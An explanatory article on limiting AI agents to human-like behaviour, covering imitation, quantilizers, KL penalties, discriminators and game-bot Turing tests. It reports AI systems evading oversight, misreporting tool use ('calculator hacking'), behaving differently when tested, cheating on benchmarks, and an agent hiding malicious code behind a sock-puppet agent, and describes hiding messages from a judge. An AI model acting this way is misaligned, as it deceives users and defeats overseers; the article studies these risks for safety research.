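# Human-likeness as a limit on AI behavior: how judges are fooled, what it costs and what it rules out

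## What it means to limit an agent to human-plausible behavior

A human-likeness limit is a rule that lets an AI agent do only what looks, or measurably is, like something a human would do. An agent here is a program that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers usually write the goal as a score (the reward) and train the agent to raise it, a method known as reinforcement learning. The score never perfectly captures what they want. It may match what they want in every situation they thought of but not in one they overlooked, and an agent that searches hard enough for a higher score is likely to find that situation. Researchers have proposed human-likeness limits in several forms since at least the mid-2010s, mostly to address this problem.

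*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples of reward-maximizing agents behaving in ways their designers did not intend. A simulated humanoid rewarded for walking developed a bizarre form of locomotion. Other agents earned reward by exploiting simulator errors, a strategy that would be useless in the real world. Systems that choose links to maximize clicks on social media have succeeded, but they have also affected people in ways no designer sought. In the most serious case, Cohen and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable agent would recognize an incentive to escape human oversight and take control of the process that sets its reward.

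*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a smaller and more recent example from ChatGPT, called "calculator hacking". OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It is hard to imagine a person coming up with the same trick. A later model, GPT-5.4, did this in about 35 of every 100,000 turns of conversation.

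If the trouble comes from strategies no person would think of, one answer is to forbid strategies no person would think of.

### The copycat agent and its promise

The simplest agent limited to human-plausible behavior is the "copycat", which predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. The name comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the now standard technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog on AI control, Christiano writes that the copycat's main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." He says you can be quite confident that it won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world, unless that is what you would do in its place. Part of the appeal is that nobody has to list the possible catastrophes in advance or write down what makes them bad.

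Imitation learning trains a model to predict and reproduce what people did in recorded situations, so it needs a supply of human examples. In *Of simulations and inductive definitions* (2016), Christiano imagines that a human does each task instead of the machine with probability 1%. The machine learns from those cases to predict what the human would do, and uses its predictions to handle the other 99%. The trained model, called an imitator, has learned a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A policy usually assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. People have policies in this sense too, even if nobody can write them down.

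Christiano thinks two obvious objections can be overcome. The first is that no human is ever in the AI's situation, with a robot's cameras for eyes and motor commands for hands. But a person can operate the robot by remote control, so that human and machine produce outputs in the same format, and the imitator can then predict the person's actions from the robot's sensor data. The second is that people may be bad at the task, as most would be at steering a robot arm joint by joint. Christiano would give the person an AI helper for the basic motions and have the new agent imitate the pair. This weakens the assurance, though he does not dwell on it, because it now covers anything the person and the helper would do together rather than what the person would do alone.

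Other designs let the agent search for its own good solutions but reject those that don't seem human. In Stuart Armstrong's *The AI, the best human advisor*, the AI may give any advice that a simulated human brain would have at least a 0.01% chance of producing. *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a 2016 post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the brain simulation with a second AI. The first AI looks for a solution with a better than even chance of working and tries to make it pass for a person's work. The second estimates the probability that a human produced it.

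The post describes this as a sort of Turing test, a test in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their behavior alone. Alan Turing meant it, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, recount, to replace the philosophical question of whether machines can think with the more practical one of whether computers can imitate human behavior. (Their own proposal is a different one. They would cap an AI's computing power and memory, or its skill at certain tasks, at something like human levels, and an agent with human-level skill can still act in ways no human would.)

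A discriminator is a model that does the judge's job. The LessWrong post illustrates this job with an example about chimpanzees. Suppose you must decide whether a tool's maker was a chimp or a human posing as one. A stick with a slightly sharpened end could plausibly be a chimp's work, but a spear with a stone tip neatly tied on could not, because chimps don't know how to tie knots. You can judge both tools without simulating a chimp's brain.

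A discriminator's accuracy is also a natural measure of success, since a discriminator that is right only half the time is guessing. Williams and colleagues used such a test for another purpose, to see whether a GPT-5.4-based discriminator could tell real sessions of a coding agent from sessions with simulated tools. At first, the simulated sessions passed for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the researchers gave the simulator more to work with.

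### Four parts, and how each can fail

All these designs have the same parts: reference humans who set the standard, a judge who applies it, a way to enforce it, and the agent.

The limit can be no safer than the humans it is modeled on, and somebody has to choose them. A commenter on another forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, worries that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would not be either. The LessWrong post would allow the agent anything a human could come up with given a year to work on the problem, which makes the agent more useful but also allows any harmful plan a person could devise in that time. Rane, in *Position*, would use the law's "reasonable person" standard instead of copying anyone in particular.

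An agent can fool the judge. People can be manipulated, and a discriminator is at a disadvantage because, as one LessWrong commenter argues, changing a stream of outputs in some important way takes less computation than detecting the change. The agent has to choose only one alteration, while the judge has to consider them all. In another commenter's example, the agent encrypts a message with a key that its recipient has published on the internet and hides the result in the lowest-order bits of an image, where it looks like random noise to anyone without the matching private key. The post's author thought this very unlikely and pointed out that those bits are not uniformly random in ordinary images, so statistics might expose the trick. That is a fair reply about images, but it doesn't address the general asymmetry.

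Enforcement usually relies on an imitator, because the reference humans aren't available for every decision. The agent might pick at random among the imitator's better options (a quantilizer), lose reward as it strays from the imitator (a KL penalty), or have to get past a discriminator. But the imitator only approximates people, and it is least accurate in situations the recordings don't cover. Cohen and colleagues point out that in a new situation it has to give some probability to actions the humans would never take, because its data can't rule them out. A reward-seeking agent can then exploit that probability.

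An agent may behave differently when it believes somebody is watching. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in a November 2026 lecture that AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for. A human-likeness limit also doesn't directly constrain motives. *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) examines the argument that current training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives that happen to lead to well-rewarded behavior. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because models learn from so much human writing. But if it is possible, an agent could behave in a human-like way during a test and still have motives that would lead it to behave differently afterward.

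### Measuring the distance from human behavior

Whether something looks human is a matter of judgment, but the gap between two policies can be a number. The one that researchers use most in this field is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single choice it is

KL(agent ‖ human) = Σ P_agent(a) × ln [ P_agent(a) / P_human(a) ]

where the sum runs over every possible action a. In words: for each action, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the agent is to choose it than the human is, then average those logarithms, weighting each action by how often the agent chooses it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

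Suppose a human picks option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time, while an agent picks each half the time. The ratio of the agent's probability to the human's is 0.5/0.9 for A, with a natural logarithm of about −0.59, and 0.5/0.1 for B, with a natural logarithm of about 1.61. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the agent picks each option: 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.51 nats.

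Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence as expected evidence. Suppose the agent's policy is acting, but an observer doesn't know whether it is the agent's or the human's. The divergence is how much evidence the observer should expect to get that it is the agent's. Seeing A counts slightly in favor of the human and seeing B counts more heavily in favor of the agent, so on average the evidence favors the agent. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and 0.51 nats multiplies them by about 1.7, which is weak evidence. But over ten independent choices of this kind, the evidence adds up to 5.1 nats, and an observer who started at even odds would typically end near 165 to 1 in favor of the agent. A difference too small to notice in one action can therefore be obvious over a long task.

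The order of the two policies matters. Swapping them in the example changes the divergence from 0.51 nats to 0.37. With the agent first, the penalty is heaviest for things the agent does and the human almost never does, and the divergence is infinite if the agent ever does something the human never does. An agent can therefore leave out some of what humans do for a moderate penalty, but it can't add much of its own. This is why the measure appeals to people worried about catastrophes.

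### Matching, plausibility and acceptability

Three standards for human-like behavior are easy to confuse. An agent matches the reference humans if it does what they do, as often as they do it, so that the KL divergence is zero. It is plausible if a judge who looks at its behavior thinks a person could have produced it. It is acceptable if a judge who understands what it did is content with it. An agent can easily meet one standard and fail another, though the copycat's promise seems to cover all three.

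Christiano's own example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human demonstrator. The human succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks in ten seconds, or drop them in a way almost indistinguishable from the human's. A slow, successful stack is acceptable and is the reason for having the robot, but it fails the matching standard because the human never stacks that slowly. Nobody wants a dropped pile, yet it would look plausible to any judge because the human sometimes drops the blocks too.

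A robot that drops the blocks every time has a KL divergence from the human of ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, because the human drops them 5% of the time. A robot that takes ten seconds to stack them, even once in a thousand trials, has an infinite divergence, because the human never takes that long. By this measure, the closest the robot can get to the human is to fail every time. Christiano takes this to be a fundamental problem with copying, because realistic machines are better than people at some things and worse at others, and can't reproduce human performance exactly in any rich domain. Without exact copying, he concludes, there is no guarantee that the agent won't do anything you wouldn't, "and moreover we don't even want such a guarantee."

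Calculator hacking looks plausible to a user who believes the model's account, because a careful person would also have searched before answering. But people don't ordinarily do what the model actually did.

Some conduct is unacceptable but thoroughly human, so a judge looking for inhuman behavior would have little reason to object to it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current AI agents hard assignments that they could cheat on. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the cheating score ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Many of the cheats were ones that people also use, such as reading the answer key or copying a competitor's work. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven of its designs were rejected, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that using it would misrepresent its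 own abilities and that it shouldn't look, and then opened the file in its next command.

A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed replacing human-likeness with approval, so that the machinery for discarding solutions a human couldn't invent would instead discard actions humans wouldn't approve of. The author replied that approval is harder to judge. Telling whether a human could have made something is a prediction problem, whereas an agent can win approval by trickery or intimidation, and the output most likely to win it may be full of lies. Christiano makes a similar distinction in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He suggests that seeking the user's approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, while imitation suits powerful ones that can successfully copy a human. He also notes that practical systems are likely to be very powerful in some respects and subhuman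 in others, so neither approach fits them well.

The worry behind this limit has become more pressing since Christiano wrote those essays. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, he says that better graders and fixes for score-gaming will help for the next few generations of models, and that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. But a human-likeness limit might not rule out the behavior he used as an example in Toronto, because people were doing that sort of thing online long before machines did. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, hid the evidence from the project's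 maintainer, and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to vouch for the request.

The value of the limit therefore depends on whether an agent can fool the judge, how much ability the agent loses by doing only what a human might do, and whether the limit excludes the strategies people fear most.

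## Ways of building the limit into an agent

Most methods of enforcing a human-likeness limit combine an imitator with a score. An agent that only imitates is no more capable than the people it copies, but if it follows only the score, it is liable to find the inhuman strategies the limit is supposed to rule out. The methods differ mainly in how far the score can override the imitator.

### Quantilizers

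Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It needs an imitator, a score and a fraction q, and it chooses an action in four steps:

1. List the actions the imitator might take, with their probabilities.
2. Rank them by score.
3. Starting from the top, keep actions until together they make up a fraction q of the imitator's probability. Discard the rest.
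4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to the imitator's probabilities.

With q = 0.01, the agent acts as the reference humans do in the highest-scoring 1% of their attempts. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that q = 1 gives plain imitation. As q shrinks toward zero, the agent comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring action that the imitator would ever take.

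The last step amounts to dividing the probability of each surviving action by q, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the imitator. Expected harm, which is the sum of each action's harm weighted by its probability, can also grow by a factor of at most 1/q. If the imitator would cause some disaster once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most once in 100. The risk is that high only if every action leading to the disaster scores in the top 1%.

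This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how the score goes wrong. But it only limits the risk to a multiple of the imitator's own, and one disaster in 100 decisions would be intolerable in most uses. To keep the risk below one in a million at q = 0.01, the imitator's risk has to be below one in 100 million. The guarantee also covers only a single decision, and the factor can compound over a long series.

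MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI system whose task is to reduce cancer rates. It could do this by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. This plan might score highly on a carelessly designed measure, but a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it because hardly any human would. The announcement also considers the objection that an agent looking only for a good enough plan could settle on building a second agent to maximize the score. A quantilizer avoids this too if the imitator gives a very low probability to building such an agent.

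Taylor also proved that no other strategy can get a higher score with the same guarantee. *when to use quantilization*, an essay on LessWrong, explains why by supposing that an adversary looks at the agent's policy and then decides which actions carry the hidden harm. The adversary will put all of it on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor, so the guarantee depends only on that factor. Given a limit on the factor, the agent scores highest by raising the probability of the best actions as far as the limit allows and dropping all the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

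*Another view of quantilizers* reaches the same algorithm by treating the score as an estimate. Suppose you know only that the score overrates what people ordinarily do by at most one point on average. An action that people take once in 10,000 times could then be overrated by 10,000 points, because it is so rare that this adds only one point to the average. An agent that maximizes the score will seek out such actions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses actions that are overrated by at most 100 points on average.

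All of this assumes that an action's hidden effects are never good. Suppose instead that people do X half the time, with a hidden benefit of 100, and Y the other half, with a hidden harm of 100, so the effects cancel out on average. If Y scores slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will do Y every time, for an average hidden harm of 100. This doubles the frequency of the harm, as the guarantee allows, but also removes the benefit that offset it.

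Carey finds that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but losses are limited, either pure imitation or outright maximization gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the unlimited case fits a fully general, autonomous task, since actions can have complex effects far into the future. According to the essay, it is an open question whether any important task fits Taylor's assumption.

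Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control problems, each with a score that differed from the real objective. In Mountain Car, the agent drives a car between two hills and should reach a finish line, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. Video Pinball used the ordinary game score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Human players supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded games respectively, and the quantilizers learned to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of them.

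In all three problems, the agents trained purely to maximize the score gamed it, and the quantilizers beat them on the real objective. But the quantilizers did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than an imitator of all the recordings, but those with larger q were hardly any better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Of the three problems, Taylor's guarantee applies only to Video Pinball. A shortage of data may be part of the reason for the weaker results, since the best 1% of the recordings comes to about 38 games in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

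Building a quantilizer from a language model would be fairly easy. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, another LessWrong post, suggests drawing many answers from a model you trust, scoring them to find the cutoff for the top fraction, and then drawing new answers until one scores above the cutoff. Another commenter asks whether a superintelligence could fill the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous plan. The reply is that the imitator produces the list, so the agent can't control what is on it. A third commenter thinks such a system would be easy to make but would probably perform too poorly to be worth using.

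A simpler approximation, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 on each draw, the chance that it appears among 100 draws is at most 1 in 100, so best-of-100 has the same worst case as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It found that as N grew, best-of-N increasingly selected actions whose scores were too optimistic. One remedy it tested, with N = 75, is to choose at random among several high-scoring candidates, which keeps a single overrated candidate from deciding the outcome and brings the method closer to a true quantilizer.

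*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the chosen answer has at most one turning point as the number of samples, N, grows. If quality rises at first and then starts to fall, drawing more samples will only lower it further.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty leaves every action the imitator might take available to the agent, but charges the agent for straying from the imitator. The agent maximizes

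average score − β × KL(agent ‖ imitator)

where the weight β sets how much extra score it takes to justify a given departure. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive the policy that does best by this measure:

P_agent(a) = P_imitator(a) × exp(score(a) / β) / Z

The formula multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, in which the imitator is the prior belief, the score is the evidence and β determines how strongly the evidence counts. An action to which the imitator gives zero probability stays at zero however well it scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes.

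The exponential makes the result very sensitive to the choice of β. Suppose the imitator would carry out a harmful plan once in 10,000 decisions, and a scoring error puts this plan one point above the other options, which are all tied.

| Weight β | Factor by which the odds of the harmful plan rise | Resulting chance of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% |
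| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

Halving the KL penalty's weight, β, from 0.2 to 0.1 makes disaster probable instead of unlikely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cap the chance of disaster at 1%, whatever the plan's score. The KL penalty sets no such cap, so a safe value of β depends on the size of the worst error in the score, which nobody knows.

An agent with a small divergence can also pose a serious risk, because divergence is an average over the agent's behavior. An agent could copy the imitator 99% of the time and in the other 1% do something catastrophic that the imitator would do once in a trillion decisions. Its divergence from the imitator would be only about 0.22 nats. By comparison, an agent that picks evenly between two harmless options has a divergence of 0.51 nats if people prefer one of them nine times out of ten. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a far larger divergence,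 about 4.6 nats, but it would do the catastrophic thing at most once in ten billion decisions.

Other measures can be even worse. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, which depends only on how much probability the agent has moved from some actions to others, so moving 1% to a catastrophe that people would practically never cause counts the same as moving 1% to a slightly unusual choice of words. They conclude that limiting total variation would give bad results even with a perfect imitation of trusted humans.

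Carey warns about adding a bonus to the score for actions that the imitator is likely to take, a method that looks much like the KL penalty. An agent trained this way tends to settle on one fixed action, and nothing limits how much hidden harm that action could do. The KL penalty also rewards the agent for varying its choices, so the best policy under it keeps some of the imitator's variety.

Language model developers have mostly used the penalty for more ordinary reasons than preventing catastrophes. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best policy is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the score captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, models trained this way became repetitive and less fluent. The penalty also keeps a model's answers similar to those on which its score was reasonably accurate. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that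 the starting model, which the penalty keeps the trained model close to, has usually had further training on example answers already. The penalty is therefore a human-likeness limit only to the extent that the starting model resembles people.

A heavier penalty limits how much the model improves. Bai and colleagues, cited by Korbak and colleagues, found that the average score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence during training, so doubling the improvement took about four times as much divergence from the starting model. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trained models to solve mathematics problems, found that raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which trained on a variety of prompts.

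Making β very small causes a different problem. If the score is pass or fail, the formula implies that a tiny β should yield the imitator's successful answers, in the same proportions in which the imitator would produce them. The agent would then succeed every time, in the ways people do. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why training may miss this result. A real model may be unable to represent the ideal policy, so training is limited to the policies the model can represent. As β shrinks, even a slight advantage in pass rate comes to outweigh any difference in closeness to the starting model. The model will then probably repeat a few reliable answers.

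Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers have since dropped it for tasks where a fixed rule can check the answer. They say the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, although dropping it is risky when the score comes from another model. In one of their runs, a small model learned to exploit the language model that graded its answers to school mathematics problems, even though the grader had the correct answers, and the small model's true performance collapsed.

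Their solution is to steer training away from answers whose score would change sharply if the answer changed slightly, on the theory that such spikes are usually errors in the score. In their experiments this worked better than a KL penalty. It may well protect the score better, but it does nothing to keep the agent's behavior human-like, so a developer who switches to it for better performance gives up whatever human-likeness limit the penalty provided.

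### Discriminators

A discriminator judges the finished work. In the 2016 LessWrong proposal for an AI that pretends to be human, the discriminator is a second AI with more computing power than the first, so that the first cannot easily outwit it. The first AI's output can go only to the second or to a text terminal. The test doesn't have to happen every time, as long as the first AI acts as if it will.

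The second AI assumes that the solution works. Otherwise, if one person in 1,000 could solve a certain problem and the AI nearly always could, a correct answer would be evidence of about 1,000 to 1 that the AI produced it, and the agent could pass only by giving wrong answers. The proposal avoids this by training the second AI only on correct human solutions, so that it judges only whether a person who solved the problem would have solved it this way.

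In principle, a discriminator measures the same thing as a KL penalty. If it had exact probabilities for both policies and started from even odds, the logarithm of its odds that a piece of work came from the agent, averaged over the agent's work, would equal the KL divergence. A real discriminator detects only some of the differences between the policies, and the agent can exploit the rest.

In reply to the proposal, Christiano argued that the first AI doesn't need a separate goal of solving the problem. If people practically never solve it, the method won't produce a good solution anyway. If they sometimes do, you can collect their successful attempts and train the first AI to imitate those. The discriminator then compares it with successful humans, so it has to succeed to pass. Adding a second goal saves no computing power and introduces the pressure to please a fallible judge that the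 limit was meant to avoid.

Keeping only the successful attempts is the same as running a quantilizer with a pass-or-fail score and q equal to the human success rate, so it limits how much more common a harmful habit can become. If people succeed 5% of the time, a harmful habit can be at most 20 times as common among the successes as among all attempts. If they succeed once in a million attempts, the limit is a factor of a million, which is nearly worthless, even if anyone could collect enough examples to train on.

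Christiano thought the more important problem was that AI systems do tasks in inhuman ways, so training one to imitate a person may be harder than training it to do the task.

### When the closest imitation is useless

The block-stacking robot in Christiano's Arbital essay against mimicry is an example of this problem that is simple enough to calculate. A robot that always drops the blocks, as the human does 5% of the time, is about 3 nats from the human, while one that always takes ten seconds to stack them is infinitely far away.

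If a real person occasionally takes ten seconds, the divergence is no longer infinite, but always failing is still closer to human behavior than always stacking the blocks slowly. Suppose the person is this slow once in 1,000 trials. A robot that always stacks slowly then has a divergence of ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, which is more than twice that of a robot that always fails. The robot can get slightly closer by mixing the two in the same ratio as the person, 1 slow success to 50 failures. This is the closest imitation available to it, and it fails about 98% of the time, although the person succeeds 95% of the time. Its divergence is still about 3 nats.

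Adding a score can make the robot succeed, but it weakens the protection. With a KL penalty, the robot will succeed 99% of the time if the score for a success is about 8.5 times β, which multiplies the odds of success over failure by nearly 5,000. Suppose people also take a harmful shortcut once in 10,000 trials, and the score wrongly counts it as a success. The same factor applies to the shortcut, and the robot will take it about 9% of the time. A quantilizer that starts from the robot's best mixture needs a q of about 0.02 to succeed reliably, so it allows a 50-fold increase in harm.

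If the human never stacks the blocks slowly, no setting of either method will help, because the imitator has no slow successes for the score to favor. Training a discriminator only on human successes won't help either. That removes the dropped piles, but every remaining example takes three seconds, so the discriminator will easily classify a ten-second stack as the robot's.

One response Christiano considers is to have a person rate how well each of the robot's actions reproduces the intended behavior, and train the robot to maximize the rating. A sensible rater would be happy with the slow stack. But the robot would again be maximizing a fallible score, and he hoped to avoid some of the problems of maximization.

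### Meeting the machine halfway

The alternative is to change what the human does. In Arbital's essay on meeting halfway, Christiano proposes that the person do the task in a way the machine can easily imitate. He describes this as a game played by Hugh, a human overseer; Arthur, the AI in training; and Eva, another AI that acts as the discriminator.

In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva tries to tell from their outputs which of them produced each one. Hugh must complete the task, but while doing so he tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur has no information about the task and aims only to pass for Hugh. The players repeat this many times, adjusting to each other until one of them can no longer improve.

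Arthur learns the task because it can fool Eva only by succeeding. Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure. Since Hugh always succeeds, any failure must be Arthur's. In the block-stacking case, Hugh would slow down and take ten seconds over each stack. The robot's slow stack would then look just like his, so the robot would no longer have any reason to drop the blocks.

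This works only for tasks within what Christiano calls the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, which can be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, each can cross a room, but the intersection of their abilities includes no way of moving. Both must be able to do the task in ways that Eva cannot tell apart. The game fails if Eva can divide all the ways of doing the task into two groups, one containing no method Hugh can learn and the other containing no method Arthur can learn.

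Christiano thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely under this scheme, because nothing in it rewards an AI for its effects on the outside world. Arthur and Eva only play the guessing game, and Hugh makes all the decisions about how to do the task. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize catastrophic consequences, it can treat them as a sign that Arthur was responsible. This gives Arthur a reason to avoid them.

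That last safeguard depends on Eva noticing the harm, so it has the same weakness as any other discriminator. The standard of human-likeness has also shifted, because Arthur copies a person who is trying to act like Arthur. Arthur's behavior could look quite strange to anyone who hadn't watched the training. The reason to trust it is that Hugh chose to act that way and would not choose anything he found unacceptable.

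The game is hard to run. Hugh cannot imitate Arthur without knowing what Eva is looking for, so Eva has to give him detailed feedback, explain its judgments or be simple enough for him to understand. He may also need AI assistants to help him. Experience with similar pairs of competing models has shown that Eva and Arthur also have to stay roughly equal in ability.

Playing the whole game for every decision would take too much labor, so Christiano would use spot checks once Arthur is in service. Most of the time, Arthur proposes an action and the system carries it out. Occasionally, at random or because another system suspects an error, the system pauses before acting. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's proposal, consults Eva about how it will judge, and proposes his own action. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which is which. Arthur gains a point if Eva is wrong and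 loses one if Eva is right. Because Arthur doesn't know which decisions will be checked, it should choose every action as if a check were coming.

Even if all this works, Arthur learns to do only what a person can do in the same way. To get further, Christiano would rely on bootstrapping, in which people use the AI systems they have already trained to help train more capable ones. He expected bootstrapping to be more subtle for Arthur than for agents trained to seek a person's approval, and he was less certain how often it would work.

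## How people judge human-likeness in video games

Since at least 2008, people have been trying to tell human players from programs in organized video game tests. These tests are a simpler version of the guessing game that Christiano imagined for Hugh, Arthur and Eva. Games suit them because a person and a program can control the same character, so the judge has only its behavior to go on. Developers also have a commercial reason to care about human-likeness, since players enjoy opponents that act like people. Unlike Eva, the judges are human, and researchers can ask them what they were looking for.

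### The BotPrize

The BotPrize was a yearly contest for programs, or bots, that could pass for human players in the first-person shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. About equal numbers of people and bots took part. Players tried to shoot each other, and each also carried a "judging gun" for tagging opponents as human or bot, according to UT Austin News in *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*. To win the grand prize, a bot had to be tagged as human more than half the time.

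No bot managed this until the fifth contest, in 2012, when two did. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report in *BotPrize 2012 Champion* that MirrorBot scored 52.2% and their own bot, UT^2, scored 51.9%. The next best bot scored 36.0% and the worst 16.0%.

UT^2 had a list of behaviors in order of priority, such as freeing itself when stuck, picking up a good weapon and fighting, and it used the first one that fit the situation. It replayed stretches of recorded human movement to explore a level, or to get out of a corner when its scripted responses failed. Simulated evolution produced the neural networks that controlled its fighting, favoring those that dealt more damage, took less damage and hit fewer walls. This would tend to produce perfect aim, an obvious giveaway, so the designers made the bot less accurate when it moved fast or fired from far away. They could also make a bot keep chasing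 one opponent long after it had stopped making sense, because people hold grudges in this way.

The bot also took part in the judging. According to Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's slides, *UT^2*, which predate the win, it was more likely to tag an opponent after a long encounter or when time was running out. Its verdicts were mostly random, but a player who never judged anyone would presumably have looked suspicious.

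MirrorBot, by the computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, copied the behavior of other players. The paper *MirrorBot* argues that this mirroring made the bot seem more human. When the bot copied a person, it was repeating human movements.

The winning scores are based on very few judgments. UT^2 received 27 and MirrorBot 23, so 14 and 12 of them, respectively, were "human". Either bot would have scored below 50% if one of its "human" judgments had gone the other way. With so few judgments, UT^2's long-run rate of fooling judges could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about 70%. Miikkulainen said the win was not a fluke, and UT^2 had also won a warm-up contest the month before.

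The human players did worse than both winners. Judges tagged them as human only 40% of the time on average, according to UT Austin News. Gizmodo objected that real people should have scored 100% and concluded that the judges had utterly failed to recognize human characteristics.

The judges rated people well above the weakest bots, but they were more likely to label either of the two winning bots "human" than to label a person so. In a choice between one of those bots and a person, a "human" label was therefore weak evidence that the player was the bot. The 50% threshold also did not depend on how people scored, so to win, a bot had to seem more human to the judges than people did. A bot that behaved exactly like the human players could expect to score about 40% and would probably not have won.

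If judges like these enforced a human-likeness limit, they would reject most of what people actually do, and an agent that learned to satisfy them would move from real human behavior toward their stereotype of it.

The contest may have caused some of the trouble. In the 2008 to 2011 contests, people also scored low, and the bots that came with the game seemed more human than any of the entries. Schrum and colleagues wondered whether having to judge changed the way people played. Later researchers worried that the verdicts were unreliable because some players concentrated on the fighting and others on the judging, so several of them had judges watch videos instead of playing.

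### The navigation Turing test

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) studied only how a character gets from one place to another. The character, in a modern 3D game, starts on an island, jumps across to the main map and runs to a target in one of 16 possible places. The judge watches two videos side by side and decides which is more likely to show a human player.

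Devlin and colleagues trained two agents by reinforcement learning, without human examples. They rewarded both agents for approaching and reaching the target, and penalized them slightly for every step and more heavily for dying, which could happen if they fell off the map. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the target, while the "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. The researchers expected the image to make the hybrid agent more human-like, since people also navigate by sight.

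Sixty Microsoft employees served as judges, 30 for each agent. They picked out the human 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one. Yet when the same judges compared the two agents directly, they usually found the hybrid more human-like. This preference was stronger among judges who had been comparing the hybrid with people (78%) than among those who had been comparing the symbolic agent with people (62%). Devlin and colleagues suggest that a verdict may depend on what else the judge has just seen. If so, a judge's verdicts don't place behavior on a single, stable scale of human-likeness.

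Devlin and colleagues mainly wanted to automate the judging, because nobody can assemble a panel of people every time an agent in training changes. They trained six discriminators on recordings of four human players and of the agents, then tested them on three other players. The two best were right 85% of the time, using only the character's position over time. Those that used video did worse, probably because they had memorized details of the training videos.

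All six discriminators did poorly at predicting which of the two agents people would find more human-like. That would make them hard to use for training, because an agent that is still far from passing can't improve without a measure of whether it is getting closer. Devlin and colleagues also advise against rewarding agents for satisfying these discriminators, since an agent can learn to exploit one that never changes.

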